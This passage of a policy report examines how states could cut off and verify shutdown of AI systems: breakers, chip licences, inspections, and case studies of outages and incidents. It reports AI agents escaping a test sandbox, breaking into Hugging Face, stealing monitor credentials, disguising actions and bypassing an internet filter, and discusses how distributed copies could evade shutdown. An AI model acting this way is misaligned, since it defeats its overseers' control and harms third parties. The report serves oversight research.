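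They think a system confined to data centers would be relatively easy to shut down in an emergency, though finding it may be hard. Investigators could start from the system's internet address, but if many copies were running on personal computers, tracking them down might be impossible. Possible last resorts include shutting down parts of the power grid, using electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and launching large-scale cyberattacks. It is unclear whether any of these would work, and all could do enormous damage.

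### Comparing the cutoffs

The times below start when somebody acts and exclude the time taken to notice a problem, make a decision and obtain legal authority.

| Cutoff | Speed | Collateral damage | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an agent's credentials | Seconds to minutes, for the credentials that staff know about | One session, agent or account | In commercial use |
| Cutting outside network links | Seconds for the operator, longer for outsiders; the model keeps computing | Everyone who uses the site remotely | Equipment exists; US legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
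| Opening a breaker between batteries and chips | Under a second | Everything on that circuit, from one rack to a whole site | Exists |
| Cutting the grid connection | Possibly days, if generators work | Possible disturbance to the wider grid | Equipment exists; US authorities cannot order it quickly |
| Firmware licence | Days or weeks, depending on stored licences | All work on the affected chips | Design only; could use some existing chips |
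| Embedded off-switch | Probably days, or at the next power-off | All work on the affected chips | Design only; needs new chips |
| FlexHEG | Depends on the rule | Potentially limited to forbidden work | Proposal; several years from strong security |

Opening a breaker is the fastest cutoff but the easiest to reverse. An embedded off-switch is slow on its own because the chip can run until its licence expires, and Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work.

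Combining a power cutoff with chip licences would fix both problems. Opening the breaker stops the chips at once, and closing it does not bring them back, because every security block restarts with an allowance of zero. The chips then need new licences, and if the inspecting state has to sign those, the host state cannot restart the site alone. The firmware version is weaker because, although a chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, it can start again on any spare licences stored in its memory.

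## Methods for checking another state's cutoffs

A circuit breaker between the batteries and the chips can stop a data center in under a second. An inspecting state has to check whether the host state's breaker is installed there, whether it works, and whether anyone could wire around it. Most published schemes for AI inspections address the harder question of what the chips are computing. Checking that people can switch the chips off is closer to ordinary electrical inspection, and much of it needs no new technology.

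### Inspecting one declared site

Suppose the host state has declared a site with 10,000 H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that such a site draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

The state being checked first hands over a register of its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which each state would list the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The state would update the list at least every 90 days, and inspectors would be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

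Inspectors can check a random sample of the 10,000 chips instead of all of them. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Inspectors also need to pick racks on the floor and look up their chips in the register, because a sample drawn only from the register would miss any chips the host had added without listing them. To keep the count accurate between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras trained on the chips and joint monitoring of the doors.

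The inspectors then trace the power from the racks back through the distribution panels and batteries to the generators and the grid. Racks usually have two separate feeds to keep the machines running if one fails, so a breaker on one feed may stop nothing. Inspectors also have to look for batteries inside the racks and cables that bypass the breaker.

Heat gives them a way to tell whether they have missed a supply. Nearly all the electricity that chips use leaves the building as heat, and in a water-cooled site the inspectors can measure it:

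heat removed (kW) = water flow (kg per second) × 4.19 × temperature rise (°C)

Removing 10 megawatts of heat from a site with cooling water that warms by 10°C takes about 239 kilograms of water per second. If the site's electricity meters add up to 8 megawatts but the water carries away 10, about 2 megawatts are coming from a power line the inspectors haven't been shown.

Inspectors also trace the network cables to the points where they leave the building, and search the roof and grounds for satellite and radio links. They then put numbered seals on the panels, the bypass connections and the unused cable ducts. The seals let the next visitor see whether someone has opened a panel, but don't stop anyone from opening one. Inspectors leave the breaker handles unsealed because the host's staff must be free to use them.

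The trial shutdown could run as follows:

1. The inspectors choose the moment and tell the host's national authority, which passes the order down its normal chain of command. The clock starts when the authority receives the request.
2. Site staff open the breakers by hand, with the building's control software disconnected.
3. Inspectors read meters on the chip side of the batteries, where the load should vanish almost at once. A meter on the grid connection is a poor guide because lights and cooling pumps continue to draw power.
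4. The pumps keep running, and over the next few minutes the difference in temperature between the incoming and outgoing water shrinks towards zero.
5. The site stays off for an agreed time, perhaps six hours. Inspectors then time the restart, which tells them how quickly the host could reverse a real shutdown.

These measurements are less useful for small loads. At the same rate of flow, a temperature difference of a tenth of a degree corresponds to 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A meter built for megawatts may also miss a load that small, so inspectors should meter the chip circuits individually and walk the hall looking for machines whose fans are still running.

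Leaving the hardware idle during the trial would not cost much. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million, or roughly $9,000 per idle hour if that price is spread over four years. Interrupted work and machines that fail on restart would probably cost more, and a host state whose armed forces depend on the site would object to the interruption itself.

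### What a successful trial leaves open

A successful trial shows that the declared chips in one building lose power when the host's staff open the breakers. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would open them in an emergency. Sending the order down the chain of command tests whether it arrives and how long it takes, but the officials know that the site will be running again in six hours, which removes their main reason to hesitate.

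The trial also does not show that the work stopped. With a day's notice, the host could move it to another site. Even without notice, an automatic system could redirect it. Inspectors can watch the network lines for a large transfer, but there won't be one if a backup site already holds the weights and needs only the users' requests.

If the system serves outside users, the inspecting state can send it questions during the blackout. An answer would prove that a copy is running somewhere else. Getting no answer would be weak evidence that the system had stopped, since the inspected state could have blocked outside users. Shutting down every declared site at once would show that none of them was covering for another, but it would not reveal undeclared sites.

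The trial leaves another gap because the model takes no part in it. Opening breakers by hand removes one way for the model to interfere, but the trial starts with a calm site and cooperative staff.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident, treating complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because every monitored chip is in a known building whose power an operator can cut from a single point. But they assume that each state already enforces the agreement at home, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It supports the view that a host state could stop its declared sites, but doesn't explain how a rival would know this.

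Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches, but only three include both.

### How ready the methods are

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that states could start physical inspections at once if they agreed to give access, while secure methods built into chips were at least two years away. They also estimated that registering chips and counting them by serial number would take less than a year, joint monitoring of a site's perimeter and doors less than two years, and chips that reveal tampering one to five years.

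MIRI's *Summary* of the study, from March 2026, draws the same contrast between inspections, which could begin almost immediately, and current chips, which are not secure against a well-resourced attacker. Because it restates the work of the institute's own researchers, it adds little independent support. Ansari does provide independent support, classing physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. He also cites an auditing framework whose strictest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception. The experts who devised it think that level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

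"Ready now" therefore describes visits to a host that broadly cooperates, and a determined cheat could still fool the inspectors. This matters less for a cutoff than for other checks. A host could disguise what its chips are computing by altering records without the change showing, but to pretend that 10,000 chips are off, it would have to fake the meters and get rid of 10 megawatts of heat while inspectors were in the building.

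Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. They designed the layers to check what chips compute, but each could also provide some evidence about a cutoff.

| Layer | Possible evidence about a cutoff | Weaknesses that Baker and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A signed record of when each chip last restarted | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side distrusts |
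| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic stops when the chips do | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | The chips have lost power | Somebody must make and install the sensors; interpreting a chip's workload from them is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden power line or a staged drill | Depends on how many people are in on the cheating, and how loyal they are |
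| Interviews with staff | Operators describe how they would carry out an order | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for sites the host did not declare | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Power meters look more promising for checking a cutoff than their view of the technical layers suggests, because most of the unsolved work is in using meters to infer what a chip is doing, and an inspector checking a shutdown only needs to know that the current has stopped.

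Harack and colleagues at Oxford estimate that states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort. They also give a reason for optimism about simple equipment: new security features would take several years to spread through the world's chips, but states might design, build and install separate monitoring devices after several months of focused work. The five-year estimate also allows for a neutral data center where both sides can analyse secret records, but a check on breakers and power lines doesn't need one.

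Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, make the strongest case for relying on people. Their August article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside staff in offices and data centers, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. Their main purpose would be to catch forbidden research, but Choussat and Khoja add that inspectors could also check that kill switches quickly shut down AI systems.

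Resident inspectors would fill the gap in continuous monitoring that Ansari identifies. They could watch unannounced drills, see electricians at work on the power lines, and notice within minutes if a stopped site came back on. Their access would be read-only, so they could observe a shutdown but not order one. But the proposal covers companies, and the systems a rival most wants to confirm are stopped may be in military buildings. Choussat and Khoja answer worries about secrecy by arguing that states can already steal AI companies' trade secrets quite easily. This is reasonable for a company whose staff often change jobs, but no defence ministry would accept it as a reason to admit foreign inspectors to its sites.

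### Checking where chips are

Location checks could help inspectors confirm a register without visiting every site. A server at a known address sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (ms) × 200 ÷ 2

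If a chip's reply arrives 3 milliseconds after a server queries it over optical fibre, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A radio link can carry signals 50% faster, so a cautious inspector would allow 450 kilometres. A host can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal arrive early. Using several servers in different places narrows down the chip's location.

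The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server, which would then respond in place of a chip on the other side of the world. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret from a capable state that had physical possession of the chip.

Even a secure version of the location check could only place a chip within a region, so it could not distinguish a declared site from a backup site 50 kilometres away. It also could not confirm a shutdown, because a chip with an unplugged network cable would fail to respond just as a chip without power would.

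Progress has been slow. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks using replies to servers would take two to four years. They estimated that an alternative, a secure processor sealed into a box with an existing chip, would take one to two years to develop and another to produce and fit. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on this kind of chip security and thought two to five more years was the most relevant estimate. MIRI wrote in 2026 that the method still required better protection against tampering. Today a state would have to send inspectors to confirm a rival's register.

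### A plan of the switches is a list of targets

A rival's military planners would learn from a thorough inspection where the chips and generators are, which power feeds supply the chips and how long the site takes to restart.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem explains much of the history of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they point out that a deal needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but monitoring can also expose a state to attack. When any monitoring thorough enough to give that assurance would also create that danger, states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Harack and colleagues, who draw on this argument, cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces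 to attack his regime.

How much the inspection of a cutoff gives away depends on what the rival already knows. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection gives nothing away if intelligence agencies have already discovered everything it would reveal. Scher and colleagues think that agencies can probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that sites ten times larger are hard to hide. Revealing the address of a big commercial site therefore does the host little harm. The site's internal wiring is more sensitive because it shows which few pieces of equipment an attacker would need to destroy. For a small military site, the address may be the most valuable secret.

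A host state would also fear that a rival who studies its switch could learn to operate it. The danger is greatest when the switch accepts commands over a network, since inspectors would learn what the commands look like and which machines receive them. Harack and colleagues raise the same worry about emergency mechanisms for pausing or permanently disabling AI systems, which an adversary might use to gain an advantage in war or industrial competition. Requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown would reduce that danger, but if a few states could veto it, shutdowns might hardly ever happen. Harack and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, whose permanent members' vetoes often prevent it from acting.

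*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that AI projects should be vulnerable to sabotage, because the threat of it could keep the great powers from racing each other to superintelligence. In its account, a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first by covert hacking and then, if that failed, by physical attack. Because each side would expect this, both would hold back.

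Some inspection proposals also discuss sabotaging or disabling a rival's AI. Choussat and Khoja, working from Hendrycks's suggestion of whole-lab inspection, present sabotage as a fallback if either country refuses access. Their examples include poisoning a rival's training data and attacking its chips with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Scher and colleagues explain that gathering chips into declared sites strengthens deterrence by making them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

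These passages would alarm anyone deciding whether the host state should admit inspectors. The threat of sabotage may persuade a state not to start a forbidden project, but it also gives the state a reason to build and hide backup sites, which makes its AI harder to stop in an emergency. The same list of sites therefore cannot easily serve both deterrence and emergency shutdown. An inspecting state that cares most about accidents has reason to play down the cutoff's usefulness as a weapon, while one that cares most about losing a race may want to emphasise it.

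### Protecting the host without losing the evidence

The best way to address a state's fear that a rival could trigger its cutoffs is to keep them under local control. Inspectors need to see a host-state engineer open the breaker, but they don't need to be able to open it themselves. A manual breaker with no network connection cannot receive a command from abroad, however well a rival understands it. Baker and colleagues likewise advise caution with any verification tool that could also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve such use.

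If the host controls the cutoff locally, the inspecting state cannot force a stop. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for chip licences. The host runs the licensing system and the inspecting state sees every licence issued, but the host could leave the agreement and keep all its chips working. This arrangement won't reassure an inspecting state that worries mainly that the host will refuse to stop, but it is adequate for the narrower claim that the host has a working cutoff.

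Managed access, a practice used in chemical weapons inspections, limits what inspectors see to what they need. Host staff could cover equipment, wipe screens and choose the route through the building, as long as the inspectors choose which racks and breakers to check. Power meters would probably reveal little about the computing. Harack and colleagues report that even detailed power data from inside a data center cannot yet reliably reveal what kind of work its chips are doing, and a meter that records one figure a minute would reveal less. They also recommend keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment.

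Data about the wider grid are more sensitive. The host would like to show that no large load is missing from its declarations without handing over a map of its power network. Harack and colleagues suggest having both sides enter their information into a secure computer that reports only whether the two accounts agree. But the inspecting state could choose its questions to learn more than it should, and the host could learn from the results how much its rival's spies already know.

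The two states could also build the inspection equipment together. A host will suspect that a rival's meter contains a transmitter or something worse, and the rival will suspect that the host's meter is rigged to read zero on request. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides examine each device together, since neither side would trust a device after the other had been alone with it. They note that simple monitoring devices don't need the most advanced chip factories, which makes joint production easier. This favours cutoffs over most other AI claims, because a power meter is about as simple as useful inspection equipment gets.

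Harack and colleagues offer a more speculative design for military sites, whose locations are secret. Engineers from both states would inspect a small data center built into a shipping container and seal it. The host would then move it anywhere it liked. Sensors inside would keep sending encrypted evidence that the container was intact, routed through the host's network to hide its location. If the signal stopped for too long, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection.

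Inspectors could use such a container to check a cutoff without knowing the container's location. They would ask the host to switch it off, then wait for its internal power sensors, which run on their own battery, to confirm the shutdown. However, a rival might locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the sensors registered it. Broken chips would also have to wait for repair or go back to the shared facility. Nobody has built such a container, and it would prove only that the chips inside it had stopped.

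### How the infrastructure-level claim scores

The infrastructure-level claim is the easiest to check by outside observation, and no method of checking the model-level claim is as direct. At a declared site, inspectors can watch the breaker open and confirm that electricity stops arriving and heat stops leaving. The host must still admit them, but they do not have to trust a chip maker or the host's account of its model. At a large site, satellites may give some corroboration by showing that the cooling equipment has stopped.

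Secrecy is the hardest criterion to judge because the answer varies with the site. Inspectors learn physical details but need not see the weights, instructions or outputs whose secrecy makes model testing difficult. A state might well accept this for a commercial data center that its rival has already photographed from orbit. It probably would not for a command bunker, and the container design is too untried to change that.

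A site can quickly restore power by closing an open breaker. If inspectors seal the breaker open and leave live meters on the circuit, they will know within seconds that someone has restored the power, but the site may be working normally an hour later. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors continually verify that switched-off chips stay off. Under their proposal, even broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Withholding chip licences would slow a restart more than a seal would, if chips with secure licensing existed.

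Cutoff trials cannot confirm that every copy of a rival state's AI can be stopped. Even simultaneous trials at every declared site, with the most careful use of meters and seals, would not reveal a copy at an undeclared site.

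## What outages, incidents and suspension orders have shown

Power failures, security breaches and government orders have interrupted data centers and AI models under harder conditions than a trial shutdown, which happens on a quiet day with a cooperative host. These interruptions provide some evidence about how long a stop takes, what keeps running afterwards and how much of the stop a foreign government could have seen.

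### Data centers that left the grid and kept running

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic controls kept trying to restore the line, and each attempt caused another fault, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each fault cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability.

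The data centers' own controls, not the utility, moved this load to backup power. Some sites had a control that counts voltage dips and typically switches to backup after three within a minute, staying there until someone switches it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts left the grid and stayed off for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* put the number of data centers at 60 in its headline.

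This incident was an unintended test of stopping AI through the grid, and it failed because backup systems took over the load almost at once. That load was 150 times what a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws.

A larger transfer followed on the morning of 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled free of its fitting on a Virginia power line. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power. That is the most that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. The first sites to leave the grid made its voltage jump, which drove more sites onto backup about a minute later. All the load was back on the grid within 30 minutes.

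Dominion, the local utility, also reported in preliminary findings that one data center had fed current back into the fault. So a line can stay live after the utility opens its breakers if a connected site has its own source of power.

A rival state could have detected both events from a distance. Grid frequency, normally 60 hertz, rises when demand suddenly falls. It reached 60.047 hertz in 2024 and 60.092 in 2026. Because frequency is nearly uniform across eastern North America, a foreign embassy in Washington could have recorded both jumps from a wall socket. But the reading would have been the same if all of those computers had shut down. To tell the difference, the rival would have needed evidence from the sites, such as the heat of running generators, and in 2026 it would have had at most half an hour to collect it.

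Grid measurements are also too coarse to confirm that one site is off. PJM puts a third transfer, on 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer said 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The two may have counted differently, but the 300-megawatt gap is enough to run 30 sites of 10,000 H100s each.

NERC's response to these events could also help identify who operates each site. Its draft rules would require the owners and operators of computing sites to register if the site draws at least 50 megawatts from a high-voltage connection. An official with a shutdown order would then know whom to call. If the host state shared the list, a rival could compare it with the host's own declarations. But 50 megawatts is enough for roughly 50,000 H100s, so a site with 40,000 would not appear.

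### How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, by running them as agents in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

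| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an earlier run of the same test. On-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | Staff take a compromised server offline, rebuild it with fixes and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
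| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of a model from the same family |

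OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but its staff were slow to see that they needed to. They could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Even on 19 July, staff took five and a half hours after the alert to make the first stops, although OpenAI's rule for its AI monitor allows 30 minutes. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, one agent solved the test problem.

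On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the agents' access and blocked the routes the agents had used, but the cutoff did not hold. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents had found another way out. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has made to the machines around it, so a host state that shows inspectors a halted system would also have to show that it had cleaned up those machines.

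OpenAI reported that the whole model family was shut down on 23 July, but six days later, and ten days after the first alert, it found another version running. OpenAI called this a "low-traffic checkpoint", meaning a little-used saved copy of the model. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's inventory was incomplete, since nothing in its account suggests that the copy was evading detection. But OpenAI owned the machines, had the records and wanted to find every copy. An inspecting state would be searching buildings it does not control, using records supplied by a host that might not want it to succeed.

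Outsiders learned of the stops only from what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July. Before that, the best outside evidence was at Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own records. A rival intelligence agency with access to those records might have connected the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI did. But it could not have confirmed the stops of 23 and 25 July, because the same data centers kept doing other work.

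The attack also subsided before anybody at OpenAI knew about it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they do not know why. A government watching from outside could easily have concluded that someone had shut the agents down, so seeing an AI system go quiet does not show that people can stop it.

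Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, the closest any of these events came to an inspection. OpenAI invited them, set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their assignment covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation or remedies, so the timeline of the stops remains the company's own account.

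The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. An inspecting state that relied on logs to confirm a stop would have the same difficulty reading them, and would have to allow for disguised actions.

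The delay was longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and the company did not learn of it until August. For at least a month, OpenAI had no reason to order a stop, however good its cutoffs were. Australia was in much the same position as an inspecting state, because it had no access to OpenAI's logs or machines.

### The order to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5

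On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later Amazon warned US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

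The models were still available when the deadline passed. Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

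A government ended hundreds of millions of people's access to a model within five hours of a written order, and about a day after the first warning. Colgan and colleagues expect that cutting a data center's power would go through the courts, which would take much longer. The order worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed it, although the company publicly disagreed with the government's reasons. The government did not have to find any machines or cut their power.

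The order restricted who could use the model but did not require anyone to stop it. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it withdrew the model from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With such a check, the company could have kept serving Americans. Its other models stayed available throughout.

The model itself probably kept running inside Anthropic during the suspension. The company trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon had reported, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. They would probably have needed to run the model to do this.

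Of all the events here, this was the easiest to observe from abroad. Anthropic posted a public notice headed *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, and anyone with an account, in any country, could see that Fable was unavailable by trying to use it. Every foreign government could therefore check with almost no effort.

Fable's unavailability was also a misleading sign of whether the underlying model was running. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored their access before Fable came back on 1 July. For some of the time that Fable was switched off for users abroad, American organisations were using the same underlying model. A rival that questioned a host state's AI during a trial shutdown would be no better able than those users to tell whether the model was still running elsewhere.

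The suspension was also easy to reverse. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users had Fable back the next day. Nobody had to rebuild anything, because Anthropic had kept the weights.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. These measures applied to training, so they did not stop finished models from running.

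On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any inference that let them use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

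These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop valuable work on its own initiative. They are weaker evidence about what a government would do in a crisis, since OpenAI was not relying on the paused models to defend itself.

Without spies in the company, a rival state could have confirmed almost none of this and would have had to take OpenAI's word for it. Stopping a training run doesn't interrupt any customer's service, so outsiders have nothing to test. If the company gives the chips other work, the site uses about as much power and gives off about as much heat as before. If the chips sit idle, satellite images might show a large site cooling down, but not which model had stopped.

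Military AI would be more like the training runs than like Fable, because it has no public users abroad who would notice if it stopped.

### None of these systems resisted at scale

The incident closest to resistance came in July, when agents at OpenAI got round network controls, regained access after a rebuild and altered some of their own records. A system that did these things to stay on would be much harder to stop. But OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Neither explanation involves an attempt to avoid shutdown, and the people stopping the agents owned the machines.

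In the other cases, nothing was trying to keep an AI system running. The data centers in Virginia stayed on because they were designed to, whatever software their chips were running. Anthropic argued with the government and then complied, and its model had no part in the decision. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary. The record also contains no case in which a government had to switch off a system its armed forces depended on, or in which a rival state's inspectors were present when a system stopped.

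The 3/n rule cannot be applied here, because there have been no trials with a system that resists at scale. Even if a host state had successfully withdrawn a dozen commercial models, a rival could not use that record to estimate the chance that a resisting system would escape the state's cutoffs.

The recorded times are probably a minimum for the search for copies. If finding every copy took ten days with willing staff and full records, it would probably take longer against a system that hid them. The times are less certain to be a minimum for the decision to act, because OpenAI's staff in June thought they were dealing with a minor problem in a test, and people who knew they faced an emergency might move much faster. The Fable order suggests that they can, at least when the target is one company's public service.

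## How distributed inference and backup sites affect both claims

OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find the last known running version of its research model, even though it was searching its own machines. A rival looking for copies across a whole country would have a much harder job. The difficulty would depend largely on how much hardware a copy needs.

### The hardware one copy needs

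The chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so one copy would occupy two servers. Their 16 chips hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the requests the model is processing.

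At 16 chips per copy, a campus of 100,000 H100s could hold 6,250 copies. Koopmanschap and Barten's power estimate works out to 1 kilowatt per chip, including the surrounding equipment, so one copy draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and the whole campus about 100 megawatts. The chips account for 11 of the 16 kilowatts, at the 700 watts per H100 that Scher and colleagues give.

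Newer equipment is more compact. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), an Nvidia GB200 rack has 72 chips with 13.4 terabytes of memory and draws 120 to 140 kilowatts. It could hold a dozen copies of the trillion-parameter model, or one copy of a model several times larger.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, and some are probably much bigger than 1 terabyte. A 5-terabyte model would need eight H100 servers and 64 kilowatts, and the campus could hold about 1,560 copies. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model fits in a single server, though it may behave differently from the version that inspectors tested.

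Two servers running a single copy can serve only a limited number of users at once, so they cannot replace a commercial service. But while they are running, the system has not stopped. They would also be easy to miss in the trial shutdown of a 10-megawatt site, because one copy left running would warm the cooling water by less than two hundredths of a degree if the water kept flowing at its normal rate.

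### Running one model across distant sites

A single copy of a model can run across several sites. The model processes each token through a series of layers, so its operators can put the early layers at one site and the later ones at another. For each token, the first site sends the second a list of numbers. If the list has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, a model producing 50 tokens per second sends about 0.8 megabytes per second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. Long prompts and large numbers of users make the traffic much heavier. If the sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, the signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to go there and back for each token, which adds at least 3 seconds to a 300-token answer.

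*Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on setups of 9 and 26 small servers. These servers were chips and slices of chips in one place, with artificial network delays to simulate distance. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) studies consumer machines connected over the public internet, where slow links are the main obstacle. Having a smaller model draft tokens for the main model to check is a common way to speed up inference, but over the internet it made the system slower because the drafts also had to cross the slow links.

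Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, divide the work differently, with one data center processing the prompt and another generating the answer. The first site has to send the second a large amount of intermediate data, which delays the start of the answer. The delay is worst for AI agents, which process long prompts and generate short replies. They propose hiding much of the delay by starting the answer at the first site while the data are in transit.

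These results suggest that a state could run a large model across several small sites, though more slowly than in one building. None of the results involved a trillion-parameter model or an attempt to hide the traffic.

Splitting a model across sites makes each part harder to find, since 16 chips spread over four sites would draw only 4 kilowatts at each. But the model needs all its layers, so cutting power at one site stops that copy until someone loads the missing layers elsewhere. A state that wanted its AI to survive a shutdown would do better to keep complete copies at several sites, as ordinary backup systems do.

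### Four places where a copy could take over

An unaltered copy of a model with the same instructions and surrounding software should behave like the original wherever it runs, so a tendency to accept shutdown travels with the weights. A circuit breaker works only in the building where it is installed. The model-level claim therefore has an advantage when work moves to another site, but only if the stop order reaches the copy. Even a perfectly obedient model will keep running at a site with no outside connection, because it won't receive the order.

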